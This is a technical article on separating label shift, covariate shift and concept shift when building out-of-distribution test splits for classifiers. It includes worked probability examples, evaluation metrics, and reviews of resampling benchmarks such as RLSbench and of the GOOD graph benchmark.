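# Separating label shift from covariate shift in out-of-distribution test splits for classifiers

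## Label shift, covariate shift and what a pure split can mean

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a headline or a row of a table, to one of a set of classes. Developers fit it to labelled training examples and then score it on separate test examples. When both sets come from the same source in the same way, the test score is a good estimate of how the classifier will do on more data of that kind. Later data often differ from the training data, and this difference is called distribution shift.

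*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. An outbreak would explain the increase. This would be label shift, because pneumonia has become more common but each case looks the same on an X-ray as it did before. Suppose instead that the clinic had bought a new scanner. The mix of patients might be the same as in August, with only the images changed, which is roughly what covariate shift means. Assuming covariate shift during an epidemic would be a mistake, because it treats the probability of pneumonia given a cough as constant when that probability has gone up.

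Benchmark designers publish datasets with a fixed split into training and test parts. Many want a test set that contains one of these changes and as little as possible of the other, because otherwise either change could explain a fall in the score. Designers can easily mix up class and appearance by accident. A textbook chapter, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, using age, hormone levels, diet or drinking habits as easily as the disease.

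### Writing the joint distribution both ways

Let x be the input and y its class. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting each input together with each class. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in testing. The product rule of probability splits the joint distribution in two ways:

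p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each input turns up, and p(y|x) is the labelling rule, meaning the probability of each class once the input is known. The class frequencies are p(y), and p(x|y) describes what the members of each class look like. Write p for training and q for testing. Each of the standard shifts changes one factor and keeps its partner:

- **Covariate shift:** q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). The inputs change and the labelling rule stays.
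- **Label shift:** q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). The class frequencies change and the inputs within each class stay. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift.
- **Concept shift:** q(x, y) = p(x) q(y|x). The same inputs now have different labels.

*Environment and Distribution Shift* gives everyday examples of concept shift, including the names Americans use for soft drinks, which vary by region, and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which change over time. Concept shift is also the hardest kind of shift to notice. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, the pictures would stay the same, and nobody could detect the change without new labels.

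*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that in both covariate shift and label shift, one conditional distribution stays fixed while a marginal distribution changes. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes label shift as selection by label and covariate shift as selection by features, which gives split designers a way to choose examples. If they choose test examples using only the labels, the draw within each class is random, so p(x|y) doesn't change. Choosing by inputs alone keeps p(y|x) fixed. If selection depends on both, or on something else such as the hospital a record came from, neither conditional distribution is guaranteed to stay the same.

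### A two-class example

Suppose classes A and B are equally common in training, and each input has a single yes-or-no feature, x. The feature is present (x = 1) in 80% of A and 20% of B, so p(x=1) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, p(A|x=1) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

If we now cut A to 10% of the test set by sampling at random within each class, the feature becomes rarer, with p(x=1) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, even though we did not select on it. Among the examples that have the feature, the share of A falls to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31, so the best guess for x = 1 changes from A to B.

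If the covariates shift instead, the labelling rule stays as it was in the training data, with p(A|x=1) = 0.8 and p(A|x=0) = 0.2. Raising p(x=1) to 0.9 then makes class A 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of the test set, up from half in the training data.

| | Training | Label shift: A cut to 10% | Covariate shift: p(x=1) raised to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| p(x=1) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
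| p(x=1\|A) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| p(x=1\|B) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| p(A\|x=1) | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| p(A\|x=0) | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

So a covariate shift in the strict sense usually changes the class frequencies too. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) writes covariate shift as q(x) p(y|x), as above, and describes it as the case where the relative frequency of labels stays constant while the environment changes, for example from day to night in wildlife surveillance. But the formula alone does not guarantee that label frequencies stay constant.

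A designer who wants the class frequencies to stay the same has to impose a further condition, q(y) = p(y). In the two-class example, that condition rules out any covariate shift, because p(A) = 0.2 + 0.6 × p(x=1) equals 0.5 only when p(x=1) is 0.5, the training value. Richer inputs can allow both. Suppose each example also has a time of day, unrelated to both the feature and the class, and 10% of the training examples come from the night. A test set with 90% night examples in each class has a different input distribution but the same labelling rule and class frequencies. Most designers of covariate-shift splits want something like this, which requires finding a part of the input that can vary without changing the class.

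Whether a split is pure covariate shift also depends on what counts as the input. In one test, Weber and colleagues use handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red for training and the colours swapped for testing. The classifier has to say which group a digit belongs to. If the input is the whole image, the labelling rule is the same in training and testing, because the digit's shape still determines its group. If the input is only the colour, the rule reverses, and the covariate shift becomes a concept shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* examines the general question of whether covariate shift still holds when the covariates carry less information, and the coloured digits are a case where it does not. This matters in practice because x need not be raw data. The theory in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) applies equally to raw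 inputs and to the representation that an upstream model computes from them. A split that keeps p(y|x) fixed for pixels may not keep it fixed for features that have lost some of the information in the image.

### When a label shift is also a covariate shift

Suppose that every input has one certain label, f(x). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* calls this deterministic labelling and objects that existing theories assume it, when real labels are often noisy. Under that assumption the line between the two shifts gives way:

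1. In training, an input x occurs only in the class f(x), so p(x|y) = 0 for every other class.
2. Label shift keeps p(x|y) as it was, zeros included. In the test set x can still come only from f(x), so the labelling rule for x is the same as before.
3. The frequency of x in the test set is q(f(x)) × p(x|f(x)), which moves whenever the frequency of its class moves.

Label shift is also covariate shift when the input determines the label, because the distribution of inputs changes and the labelling rule does not. For example, if a feature x is present in all of class A and none of class B, cutting A from 50% to 10% of the data lowers p(x=1) from 0.5 to 0.1 but leaves p(A|x=1) at 1. Covariate shift is not always label shift, however. Replacing photographs of cats and dogs with cartoons of them preserves the labelling rule but changes p(x|y), which label shift holds fixed.

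For image benchmarks, this overlap is closer to the normal case than to the degenerate one *Environment and Distribution Shift* treats it as. A typical benchmark gives each picture a single label and counts every other answer as wrong, so a designer cannot literally aim for "label shift without covariate shift" there.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift and label shift so that no shift can be both. In their scheme, covariate shift occurs only in problems where the input causes the class, such as fraud detection, where a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Label shift occurs only where the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Applying the scheme requires knowing the causal direction, which can be argued either way for a labelled photograph, because the animal produced the picture and the picture led the annotator to the label. Where the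 class causes the input, a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed counts as concept shift. Familiar species photographed at night, in unchanged proportions, would therefore count as concept shift, although most papers on image benchmarks would call this covariate shift.

### Classes that never occur in training

In the extreme case of label shift, a class in the test set has a training frequency of zero. Lipton and colleagues assume this does not happen. Their correction weights each class by the ratio q(y)/p(y), which is undefined when p(y) is zero. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) allows this case and uses the arrival of COVID-19 as its motivating example. Its setting has k known classes, whose p(x|y) stays fixed and whose frequencies may change, and a class k+1 with probability zero in training. If the new class is also absent from the test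 data, the setting reduces to ordinary label shift.

Weber and colleagues also count new classes as label shift. They measure the size of a shift by the Hellinger distance between the two sets of class frequencies, which runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no overlap. Cutting A from 50% to 10% in the example gives a distance of about 0.32. A test set made up wholly of new classes gives the maximum, 1.

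Nobody can check that a split with new classes is pure, because p(x|y) for a new class has no counterpart in training to compare it with. Designers need a substitute criterion, such as taking the new classes from the same image collection as the old ones, as Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) did in *ImageNet-OOD*.

### What papers mean by "semantic shift"

Many papers on images call the arrival of new classes semantic shift, but their definitions vary. Yang and colleagues define it by disjoint label sets, meaning that no class in the test set occurs in training. This is the clearest definition, though it still depends on how finely the classes are drawn. In their example, a classifier has learned only "dog" and "vehicle", so a cat is a new class. But if the classifier has in effect learned to separate "animal" from "vehicle", the cat is an unfamiliar-looking animal and the shift is a covariate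 shift.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines semantic shift in two ways. In the experimental setup, it means that p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays fixed. That is the formula for concept shift, and it is hard to reconcile with new classes. If the training data had no bicycles, pictures of bicycles change p(x). The formula would fit only if the training data already included bicycles under another label. Later, the paper separates the attributes that determine an image's category from those that can vary freely, and defines semantic shift as a change in the distribution of the former. This definition suits new classes much better, but read literally, it also covers a change in class proportions alone.

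More recent papers define semantic shift in more varied ways. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) equates it with any difference in p(y), and then relates it to unseen classes. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a change in p(y), but requires that the change introduce new classes. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) treats semantic shift and concept shift as the same thing, a change in p(y|x) whether or not p(x) also changes.

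The table shows how these differences matter in practice by applying each definition to the label shift from the worked example and to a test set that contains only new classes.

| Source | Semantic shift is | Does cutting A to 10% count? | Do new classes count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | disjoint label sets | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, setup | p(y\|x) changes, p(x) fixed | No, p(x) moves | Only if they bring no new inputs |
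| Wang and colleagues, later framework | category-settling attributes change in distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Gabetni and colleagues | p(y) changes | Yes | Yes |
| Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | p(y) changes until new classes appear | No | Yes |
| Tamang and colleagues | p(y\|x) changes, p(x) free | Yes | Yes, in their examples |

None of this is new. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues were already collecting incompatible definitions of covariate shift, including one under which p(y|x) changes.

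From here on, *label shift* means a change in p(y) with p(x|y) fixed. *Unseen-class shift* is its extreme case, where test classes never occur in training, as in the disjoint label sets of Yang and colleagues. *Covariate shift* means a change in p(x) with p(y|x) fixed. In split design, it refers to known classes with unfamiliar inputs. *Concept shift* means a change in the labelling rule, so that a careful annotator would give the same input a different label. The fall of p(A|x=1) from 0.8 to 0.31 follows from the class frequencies through Bayes' rule, so it is not concept shift in this sense.

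A *pure split* is a test set that contains one named shift and keeps the others as close to zero as the data allow. Because the definitions overlap, calling a split pure is meaningful only if the designer says what stays fixed. A label-shift split keeps p(x|y) fixed, while a covariate-shift split keeps p(y|x) fixed and, if the designer has added the condition, p(y) as well.

### Test sets and scores

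The in-distribution (ID) test set is the baseline for measuring the effect of a shift, and consists of held-out data drawn in the same way as the training data. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set is held-out data drawn to differ in a chosen way. The gap between the classifier's scores on the two sets measures the effect of the shift. Usage of these terms also varies. In research on OOD detection, where the task is to flag inputs the classifier should not be answering, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues count covariate-shifted pictures of known classes as ID because the classifier should be able to handle them.

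Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Macro recall takes the share of each class that the classifier gets right and averages these shares with equal weight. Macro F1 does the same with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct:

F1 for a class = 2 × correct predictions of it / (all predictions of it + all true members of it)

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that macro recall does not depend on class proportions, while accuracy and macro F1 do. The macro F1 result goes against a common reason for choosing that metric, that it treats all classes equally. Opitz also notes that the name "macro F1" is used for the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall, which can differ from the average of the class F1 scores by as much as 0.5. Below, macro F1 means the average of the class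 F1 scores.

The two-class example shows why the choice of metric matters. A classifier that answers A when x = 1 and B otherwise gets 80% of each class right on the training distribution, and its accuracy, macro F1 and macro recall are all 0.80. If label shift reduces A to 10% of examples, the classifier still gets 80% of each class right and accuracy stays at 0.80, but macro F1 drops to 0.66 because precision on A falls, with 18 of every 26 A answers now wrong. The covariate shift, with p(x=1) at 0.9, gives the same accuracy and macro F1. Those two scores therefore can't distinguish the shifts, but macro recall can, since it is 0.80 under the label shift and 0.64 under the covariate shift.

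Accuracy stayed the same in both cases only because this classifier is right 80% of the time for every value of x and was equally accurate on both classes in training. A classifier that gets 90% of A and 50% of B right would drop from 0.70 to 0.54 accuracy under the same cut in A, again with no change in its accuracy on either class.

The usual metric for OOD detectors is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold for flagging varies. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random ID example a higher score than a random OOD one, so chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC depends on what the two groups contain, but a designer can mix them in any ratio without changing it. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warns that this makes AUROC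 less than ideal when one group is far larger than the other. Suppose a detector catches 90% of OOD inputs and raises a false alarm on 10% of ID inputs, which is consistent with a high AUROC. If one input in a thousand is OOD, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms will be correct.

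## Changing class proportions by resampling: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and RLSbench

The simplest way to build a label-shift split is to change how many examples of each class go into the test set. This requires only a labelled dataset, so it works equally well for images, text and tables. Lipton and colleagues used three versions of this approach in 2018 to test their method for estimating class frequencies, and the third is still common.

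### Three sampling procedures

Lipton and colleagues first divide the data into training, validation and test parts. They then choose class proportions for each part and resample within it to match. They draw with replacement, so the same image can appear more than once. If they resampled before dividing the data, copies of one image could end up in both training and test.

**Knock-out shift**

1. Choose one class and a fraction δ.
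2. Delete a random fraction δ of that class from the training and validation parts.
3. Leave the test part alone.

**Tweak-one shift**

1. Choose one of the k classes and give it a share ρ.
2. Give each of the other classes (1 − ρ)/(k − 1).
3. Draw examples at random within each class to match these shares.

**Dirichlet shift**

1. Choose a positive number α.
2. Draw all k shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of positive numbers that add up to one. One way is to draw a number for each class from a gamma distribution with shape α and divide each number by the total.
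3. Draw examples at random within each class to match these shares.

Knock-out creates the shift by changing the training data. With ten equally common classes, deleting half of one class's training examples reduces its share of the training data to 5.3% (0.05/0.95), while its share of the test data stays at 10%. Deleting all of its training examples would produce an unseen-class shift. In tweak-one with ten classes, ρ = 0.1 means no shift, ρ = 0 removes the chosen class from the test set, and ρ = 1 removes all the other classes.

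In the Dirichlet version, a smaller α gives a larger shift. With ten classes, each class's share averages 10% at any α, but its standard deviation is about 21 percentage points at α = 0.1, 9 points at α = 1 and 3 points at α = 10.

### Why random selection keeps p(x|y) fixed

Let s = 1 mean that an example gets into the test set. In all three procedures the chance of selection depends on the class alone, so P(s=1|x, y) = r(y) for some function r. Bayes' rule within class y then gives

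p(x|y, s=1) = p(x|y) × r(y) / r(y) = p(x|y)

The selection rate cancels out because it depends only on the class y. If the designer shrank a class by discarding its blurriest pictures, or by keeping the first 200 files in a folder sorted by camera, the rate would also depend on x and would not cancel.

The equality holds exactly for the distribution but only approximately for any one draw. If 30% of the pictures in a large class show animals at night, a random draw of 1,000 will almost always contain between 27% and 33% night pictures, but a draw of 20 could easily contain 10% or 50%. A very small class can therefore undergo a covariate shift by chance, even when the procedure is correct.

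Lipton and colleagues prove a useful consequence. If p(x|y) stays fixed, so does the chance that a given classifier answers "cat" when shown a dog, and likewise for every other pair of classes. The classifier's recall on each class is the same before and after the shift, up to sampling noise, and its accuracy on the shifted test set is

accuracy = sum over classes of q(y) × recall on y

We can therefore calculate a fixed classifier's accuracy under any class proportions from its per-class recalls on the ordinary test set, without building a shifted one. We learn something new from resampling mainly when we evaluate methods that use the test data, either to estimate its class proportions or to adapt to it.

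### The 2018 experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The method Lipton and colleagues tested counts a classifier's predictions on unlabelled test data and solves for the class shares that would produce those counts. The classifier in the earlier two-class example predicts A for 80% of true A's and 20% of true B's. If 26% of its predictions on the new data are A, then the share a of class A satisfies 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.26, which gives a = 0.1. The calculation relies on p(x|y) being fixed, and the resampling keeps it fixed, so the experiments show how the method performs under ideal conditions.

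Their first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They divided its training data into three parts of 20,000 images and removed some of the fives. They trained a small neural network on the first part, used it to classify the other two, and compared the two sets of predictions with a statistical test. The test raised false alarms at the intended rate when no fives were removed. When half were removed, it detected the shift more often than the leading alternative, a kernel test that compared the images directly. It performed nearly as well as a test that used the true labels.

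To test their estimates of the class shares, they kept the training classes equally common and drew the test shares at α = 0.1, 1 and 10. The rival method, kernel mean matching, was not feasible on more than about 8,000 examples. Up to that size, its error appeared to fall more slowly than their method's as the data grew.

CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was too large for the rival method, so Lipton and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one retrained with each class weighted by its estimated ratio q(y)/p(y). They ran tweak-one with ρ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, averaging over all ten choices of class, and Dirichlet shift with 20 draws for each α from 0.001 to 1,000. They report that the weighting improved predictions. The classifier was the same kind of two-layer network they used for MNIST, which was weak on photographs even in 2018, so the accuracies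 are now only of historical interest. Lipton and colleagues also warn that the correction can make a classifier worse when no shift has occurred, and propose applying it only after a test has detected a shift.

### How large the test set can be

Many designers prefer to sample without replacement, so that no example appears twice. The rarest classes and the largest target shares then limit the size of the test set. A test set of N examples needs N × q(y) from class y, and this can't exceed the number available, n(y). Since this must hold for every class,

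N ≤ the smallest value, over all classes, of n(y) / q(y)

The CIFAR-10 test set has ten classes of 1,000 images each. With ρ = 0.5, the favoured class allows a resampled test set of at most 1,000/0.5 = 2,000 images, while each of the other classes would allow 18,000, so N is 2,000. The resampled set uses all 1,000 images of the favoured class and about 111 of each of the others, leaving 8,000 images unused.

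A rare class can limit N just as much, even when it isn't favoured. If a class has 20 images and a target share of 10%, N cannot exceed 200, however many images the other classes have. This is one reason designers drop rare classes.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) lists one example draw of ten class shares for each of six values of α. The table below applies the limit to those draws, again with 1,000 images per class, and gives each draw's Hellinger distance from equal shares.

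| α | Largest share | Smallest share | Hellinger distance | Largest N without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.57 | 2,257 |
| 0.5 | 69.3% | 0.1% | 0.53 | 1,443 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 0.2% | 0.42 | 2,155 |
| 3 | 20.3% | 3.8% | 0.18 | 4,926 |
| 5 | 18.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 5,319 |
| 10 | 13.0% | 5.8% | 0.08 | 7,692 |

Resampling to create a severe shift discards most of the data and leaves some classes nearly empty. At α = 0.5, the rarest classes would have one or two images each in a test set of 1,443, far too few to measure recall. The draws also vary so much that the largest class has a bigger share in the draw at α = 0.5 than in the one at α = 0.1, although smaller values of α produce more severe shifts on average. Lipton and colleagues were right to average over 20 draws, because a single draw is weak evidence about the effect of a given α.

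Sampling with replacement removes the limit but introduces duplicates. Suppose we want 10,000 test examples at ρ = 0.5 from the same ten classes. The favoured class now needs 5,000 draws from 1,000 images, so each image appears five times on average. If the classifier gets 80% of the class right, treating the draws as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, but the true figure is about 1.4 points because the repeats carry no new information. For the class with 20 images, a 10% share of 10,000 means about 50 copies of each image, so misclassifying one image lowers recall on that class by 5 points.

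*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) avoids repeats more simply, by multiplying the size of each class by its Dirichlet share and rounding down. No class can run out, because every share is below one. But if the classes start out equal in size, the whole test set is no bigger than one original class, or about 1,000 images in the example, even though the limit would allow more. The paper also uses a long-tailed list of shares, in which a few classes are common and most are rare, and shuffles which class gets which share. Every test set is then equally imbalanced and only the choice of common classes varies, whereas with Dirichlet draws the degree of imbalance varies too.

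### RLSbench: adding label shift to natural shifts

In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) applied Dirichlet sampling on a much larger scale and deliberately combined label shift with changes in how the inputs look. They studied domain adaptation, in which a method trains on labelled data from one domain, the source, and unlabelled data from another, the target. Popular benchmarks for this task change the inputs' appearance, for example from photographs to sketches, but hardly change the class proportions. Garg and colleagues suspected that methods developed on such benchmarks would fail when the proportions changed too.

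They also thought that the opposite simplification, a strict label shift with p(x|y) exactly fixed, seldom holds in practice. During the COVID-19 epidemic, for example, the share of positive cases, p(y), changed, but so did treatment protocols, the ages of infected people and the virus itself, so the typical positive case changed too. Their "relaxed label shift" allows any change in p(y) but requires the distance between p(x|y) in the source and in the target to be at most some small ε for every class. They concede that this condition is hard to check with a finite sample, so they rely instead on domain shifts that other benchmarks already treat as natural.

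The benchmark draws on 14 datasets. Eleven contain images, two contain tables and one contains text. They provide 56 pairs of source and target, such as tissue slides from different hospitals, satellite images from different periods, and hospital readmission records from 2008 paired with those of later years. For each pair, the sampling works as follows:

1. Leave the source proportions as they are. Garg and colleagues reason that a developer can often curate training data but has little control over what arrives after deployment.
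2. Take the target's original class shares and multiply each by α, which is 0.5, 1, 3 or 10.
3. Use the results as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, draw new target shares from it, and resample the target to match.
4. Repeat with a second random seed, and include the original target shares as a fifth, unshifted setting.

The 56 pairs, five settings and two seeds make 560 combinations. The methods train on 80% of each target dataset without its labels, and the labels of the remaining 20% are used only for the final evaluation.

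Step 2 defines α differently from the 2018 procedure. Lipton and colleagues give every class the parameter α, whereas in RLSbench the parameters of all the classes add up to α. With ten equally common classes, α = 10 in RLSbench gives each class a parameter of 1, which produces the same shifts as α = 1 in the 2018 procedure. Comparing severities across papers therefore requires checking which convention each paper uses.

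A source-target pair with both a natural shift and resampled class proportions mixes the two changes, but RLSbench as a whole separates them quite well because it includes the same target domain with several sets of proportions. Comparing α = 0.5 with the unshifted setting on one target isolates the label shift, because both samples come from the same p(x|y). Garg and colleagues also include held-out source data as a target, and resampling it gives strict label shift.

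#### What broke, and what the correction recovered

Garg and colleagues trained more than 30,000 models and compared 13 adaptation methods with a baseline classifier trained only on the source data. They report each method's accuracy minus the baseline's, which removes the part of any change in accuracy that comes from some classes being easier than others.

On the image datasets, the methods often beat the baseline, which ignores the target data, when the target proportions were unshifted. Shifting them with α = 10 or 3 made little difference. At α = 1 and 0.5, every method got worse, and all except Noisy Student, which trains on its own predictions for the unlabelled data, often fell below the baseline.

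Methods that align the two domains are likely to have trouble when class proportions differ, because they train the network to give source and target examples the same overall distribution of features. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the source and the target is 90% cats. The two distributions can match only if about 40% of the target examples, all of them cats, get features that match those of source dogs. Earlier work had shown this failure in theory and in experiments. Garg and colleagues found similar failures in methods that don't align domains, including self-training and methods that adjust a trained network on test data.

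Their correction has two steps, and works with almost any adaptation method:

1. **Re-sample.** Balance the source data by class. Before each pass through the data, label the target examples with the current classifier's own predictions and balance them by those predicted classes.
2. **Re-weight.** After training, estimate the target's class shares from the classifier's answers, using methods like the one from 2018. Multiply each predicted probability by the estimated share of its class, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

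As an example of the second step, suppose the classifier gives an input a 0.6 probability of being A and 0.4 of being B, and the estimated share of A is 10%. Multiplying each probability by the estimated share of its class gives 0.06 for A and 0.36 for B. The corrected probability of A is then 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14, so the prediction changes from A to B.

Together, the two steps often recovered 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy under large label shifts, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when class proportions had not changed. Older methods with the correction also beat three methods designed for this combination of shifts, all of which often fell below the baseline at the severe settings. Re-weighting alone could slightly harm some methods when the shift was small, consistent with the warning from 2018.

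The estimates of the class shares are theoretically guaranteed only when p(x|y) is fixed, a condition the natural shifts violate. Garg and colleagues found that the estimates still helped, but their quality depended on the kind of natural shift, and the corrected results fell short of what the true shares would have allowed.

The evidence is strongest for images, which supply 43 of the 56 pairs. The text results all come from three pairs in one dataset of online comments, where the source-only classifier with re-weighting outperformed every adaptation method overall. On tabular data, the rule for when to stop training mattered about as much as the correction did. Choosing the stopping point with target labels, which a real user would not have, changed accuracy by about 8 points.

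### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, used the RLSbench sampling scheme to study conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible classes for each input. The set should contain the right class at a chosen rate, here 90%, but this guarantee fails when the data shift. They tested iWildCam, which contains animal photographs from camera traps, and ImageNet-C, which contains ordinary photographs corrupted by noise, fog and similar effects. They used each dataset first with its existing shift alone and then with a Dirichlet shift added.

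They sampled without replacement, so the number of images in each class limited the size of the test set. They chose an α of 10, which left around 300 test examples, because smaller values could leave fewer than 50. ImageNet-C has only 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so no class can make up more than a sixth of a 300-image test set.

The table shows the percentage of sets that contained the right class before and after the label shift was added. "Entropy scaling" is an earlier correction that enlarges the sets when the model is uncertain, and "optimal transport" is the better of the paper's two methods.

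| | iWildCam | iWildCam + label shift | ImageNet-C, most severe | ImageNet-C, most severe + label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6 | 82.5 | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| Entropy scaling | 95.2 | 88.6 | 86.1 | 31.2 |
| Optimal transport | 88.2 | 88.2 | 84.0 | 84.5 |

Without a correction, adding the label shift made little difference on average, though results varied more from run to run, partly because the test sets were smaller. With entropy scaling, adding the label shift removed nearly all of the method's benefit on the corrupted photographs. Testing entropy scaling on ImageNet-C alone would not have shown this, just as the older adaptation benchmarks did not show the failures seen in RLSbench.

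In software testing, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 ways of choosing which unlabelled inputs to send to human annotators. None of the 26 earlier papers they surveyed had tried label shift. They chose fixed shares in place of random draws:

- **Android apps:** 80% malware and 20% harmless apps, where malware had been much the rarer class. They describe this as a high-threat environment.
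- **Film reviews:** 80% positive and 20% negative.
- **MNIST:** roughly 34% zeros, 15% each of digits 1 to 3, 5% each of 4 to 6, and 2% each of 7 to 9.

These figures overstate the shift in the finished test sets, because Zhang and colleagues used shifted data for only half of each set and original data for the rest. The malware share in the finished set must therefore be between 40% and 65%. The MNIST set also exceeds the size limit, because its shifted half of 5,000 images needs about 1,700 zeros and the standard MNIST test set contains only 980. Zhang and colleagues must have repeated some zeros or taken more from elsewhere.

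Accuracy changed little under these shifts, going from 99.2% to 97.8% on the apps, from 87.6% to 88.0% on the reviews and from 98.7% to 99.0% on the digits. Adversarial changes to the inputs brought all three below 60%. Since resampling does not change the recall on each class, the drop on the apps suggests that the model was somewhat worse at recognising malware than harmless apps, a difference that had little effect on accuracy with the original class proportions.

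Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of the 15 selection methods stayed much the same across every kind of shift they tried. For label shift this is fairly weak evidence, because the diluted test sets affected the models so little. Zhang and colleagues had picked the class proportions arbitrarily, so they repeated the test on digits and reviews with the proportions reversed, making nines the most common digit and 80% of the reviews negative. The methods that had found the most errors still did so, and selecting varied inputs still gave good estimates of accuracy.

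## Changing the inputs while holding the classes: GOOD and OOD-Chameleon

Unlike class-proportion sampling, a covariate split keeps the same classes in the same proportions and changes the inputs. The designer first has to decide which part of the input should change. This is easiest when the dataset already records an attribute of each example besides its class, such as the length of a sentence or the background of a photograph.

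### Sorting by one attribute and cutting

Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, built such splits for graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. A molecule is a graph of atoms and chemical bonds, and a body of research is a graph of papers and citations. The benchmark has 11 datasets and is still widely used, according to *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025). For real data the procedure is:

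1. Pick an attribute that should have nothing to do with the label.
2. Sort the graphs by that attribute.
3. Cut the sorted list into domains, for example five domains of 20% each.
4. Assign whole domains to training, OOD validation and the OOD test.
5. Shuffle the training part and hold some of it back as the ID validation and test sets.

One of the datasets records whether each molecule inhibits HIV replication. Gui and colleagues split it once by scaffold, the structural core of the molecule, and once by size. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the size ranges: training molecules have 17 to 222 atoms, validation molecules 15 or 16, and test molecules 2 to 14.

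Artificial data does not need to be sorted. Gui and colleagues turned MNIST digits into coloured graphs, using five colours for training, a sixth for validation and a seventh for the test. They also generated graphs by joining a small motif, which alone determines the class, to a larger base graph. The bases are wheels, trees and ladders in the training set and paths in the test set.

Gui and colleagues argue that covariate shift can happen only in features unrelated to the label. The definition of covariate shift is less strict, since any selection by inputs alone keeps p(y|x) fixed. Selecting by an unrelated attribute is useful because it also keeps the class frequencies fixed. If p(y|a) = p(y) for every value a of the attribute, every domain has the same mix of classes, so the test split has that mix whichever domains go into it.

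### The concept-shift split

For each attribute, GOOD also has a split in which the attribute's link to the label changes. In one training group of the motif data, 99% of "house" motifs are attached to wheel bases, and the other two motifs are paired about as often with particular bases. In the test set, motif and base are unrelated. Real graphs can't be rebuilt like this, so Gui and colleagues select each graph for the first group with a probability that depends on both its attribute and its label. They remove the selected graphs, repeat the process for the next group, and put the remaining graphs in the last one.

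As with the red and green digits described earlier, the rule for labelling the whole graph has not changed, only the rule for guessing the class from the base. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) has clearer names for the two situations. Diversity shift comes from features that occur on only one side of the split, and correlation shift comes from features that occur on both sides but go with different labels. GOOD's covariate splits mostly show diversity shift, and its concept splits mostly show correlation shift. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that their concept splits also change p(x).

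The table gives results for ordinary training, averaged over ten runs. The HIV scores are AUROC times 100, and the others are accuracy in percent.

| Data and attribute | Covariate, ID | Covariate, OOD | Concept, ID | Concept, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, scaffold | 82.8 | 69.6 | 84.2 | 72.3 |
| HIV, size | 83.7 | 59.9 | 88.1 | 63.3 |
| Digits, colour | 78.0 | 28.6 | 90.0 | 42.9 |
| Motifs, base | 92.6 | 68.7 | 92.0 | 81.4 |
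| Film reviews, length | 89.8 | 81.3 | 94.4 | 72.4 |
| Papers, year | 72.7 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 67.3 |

Every split lowered the score, with covariate losses ranging from under 2 points for papers to 49 for digits. *Graph Label Alignment* (2026) found that scaffold splits also lowered AUROC on five of six molecular datasets, compared with random splits of the same sizes, but with only one untuned training run per split.

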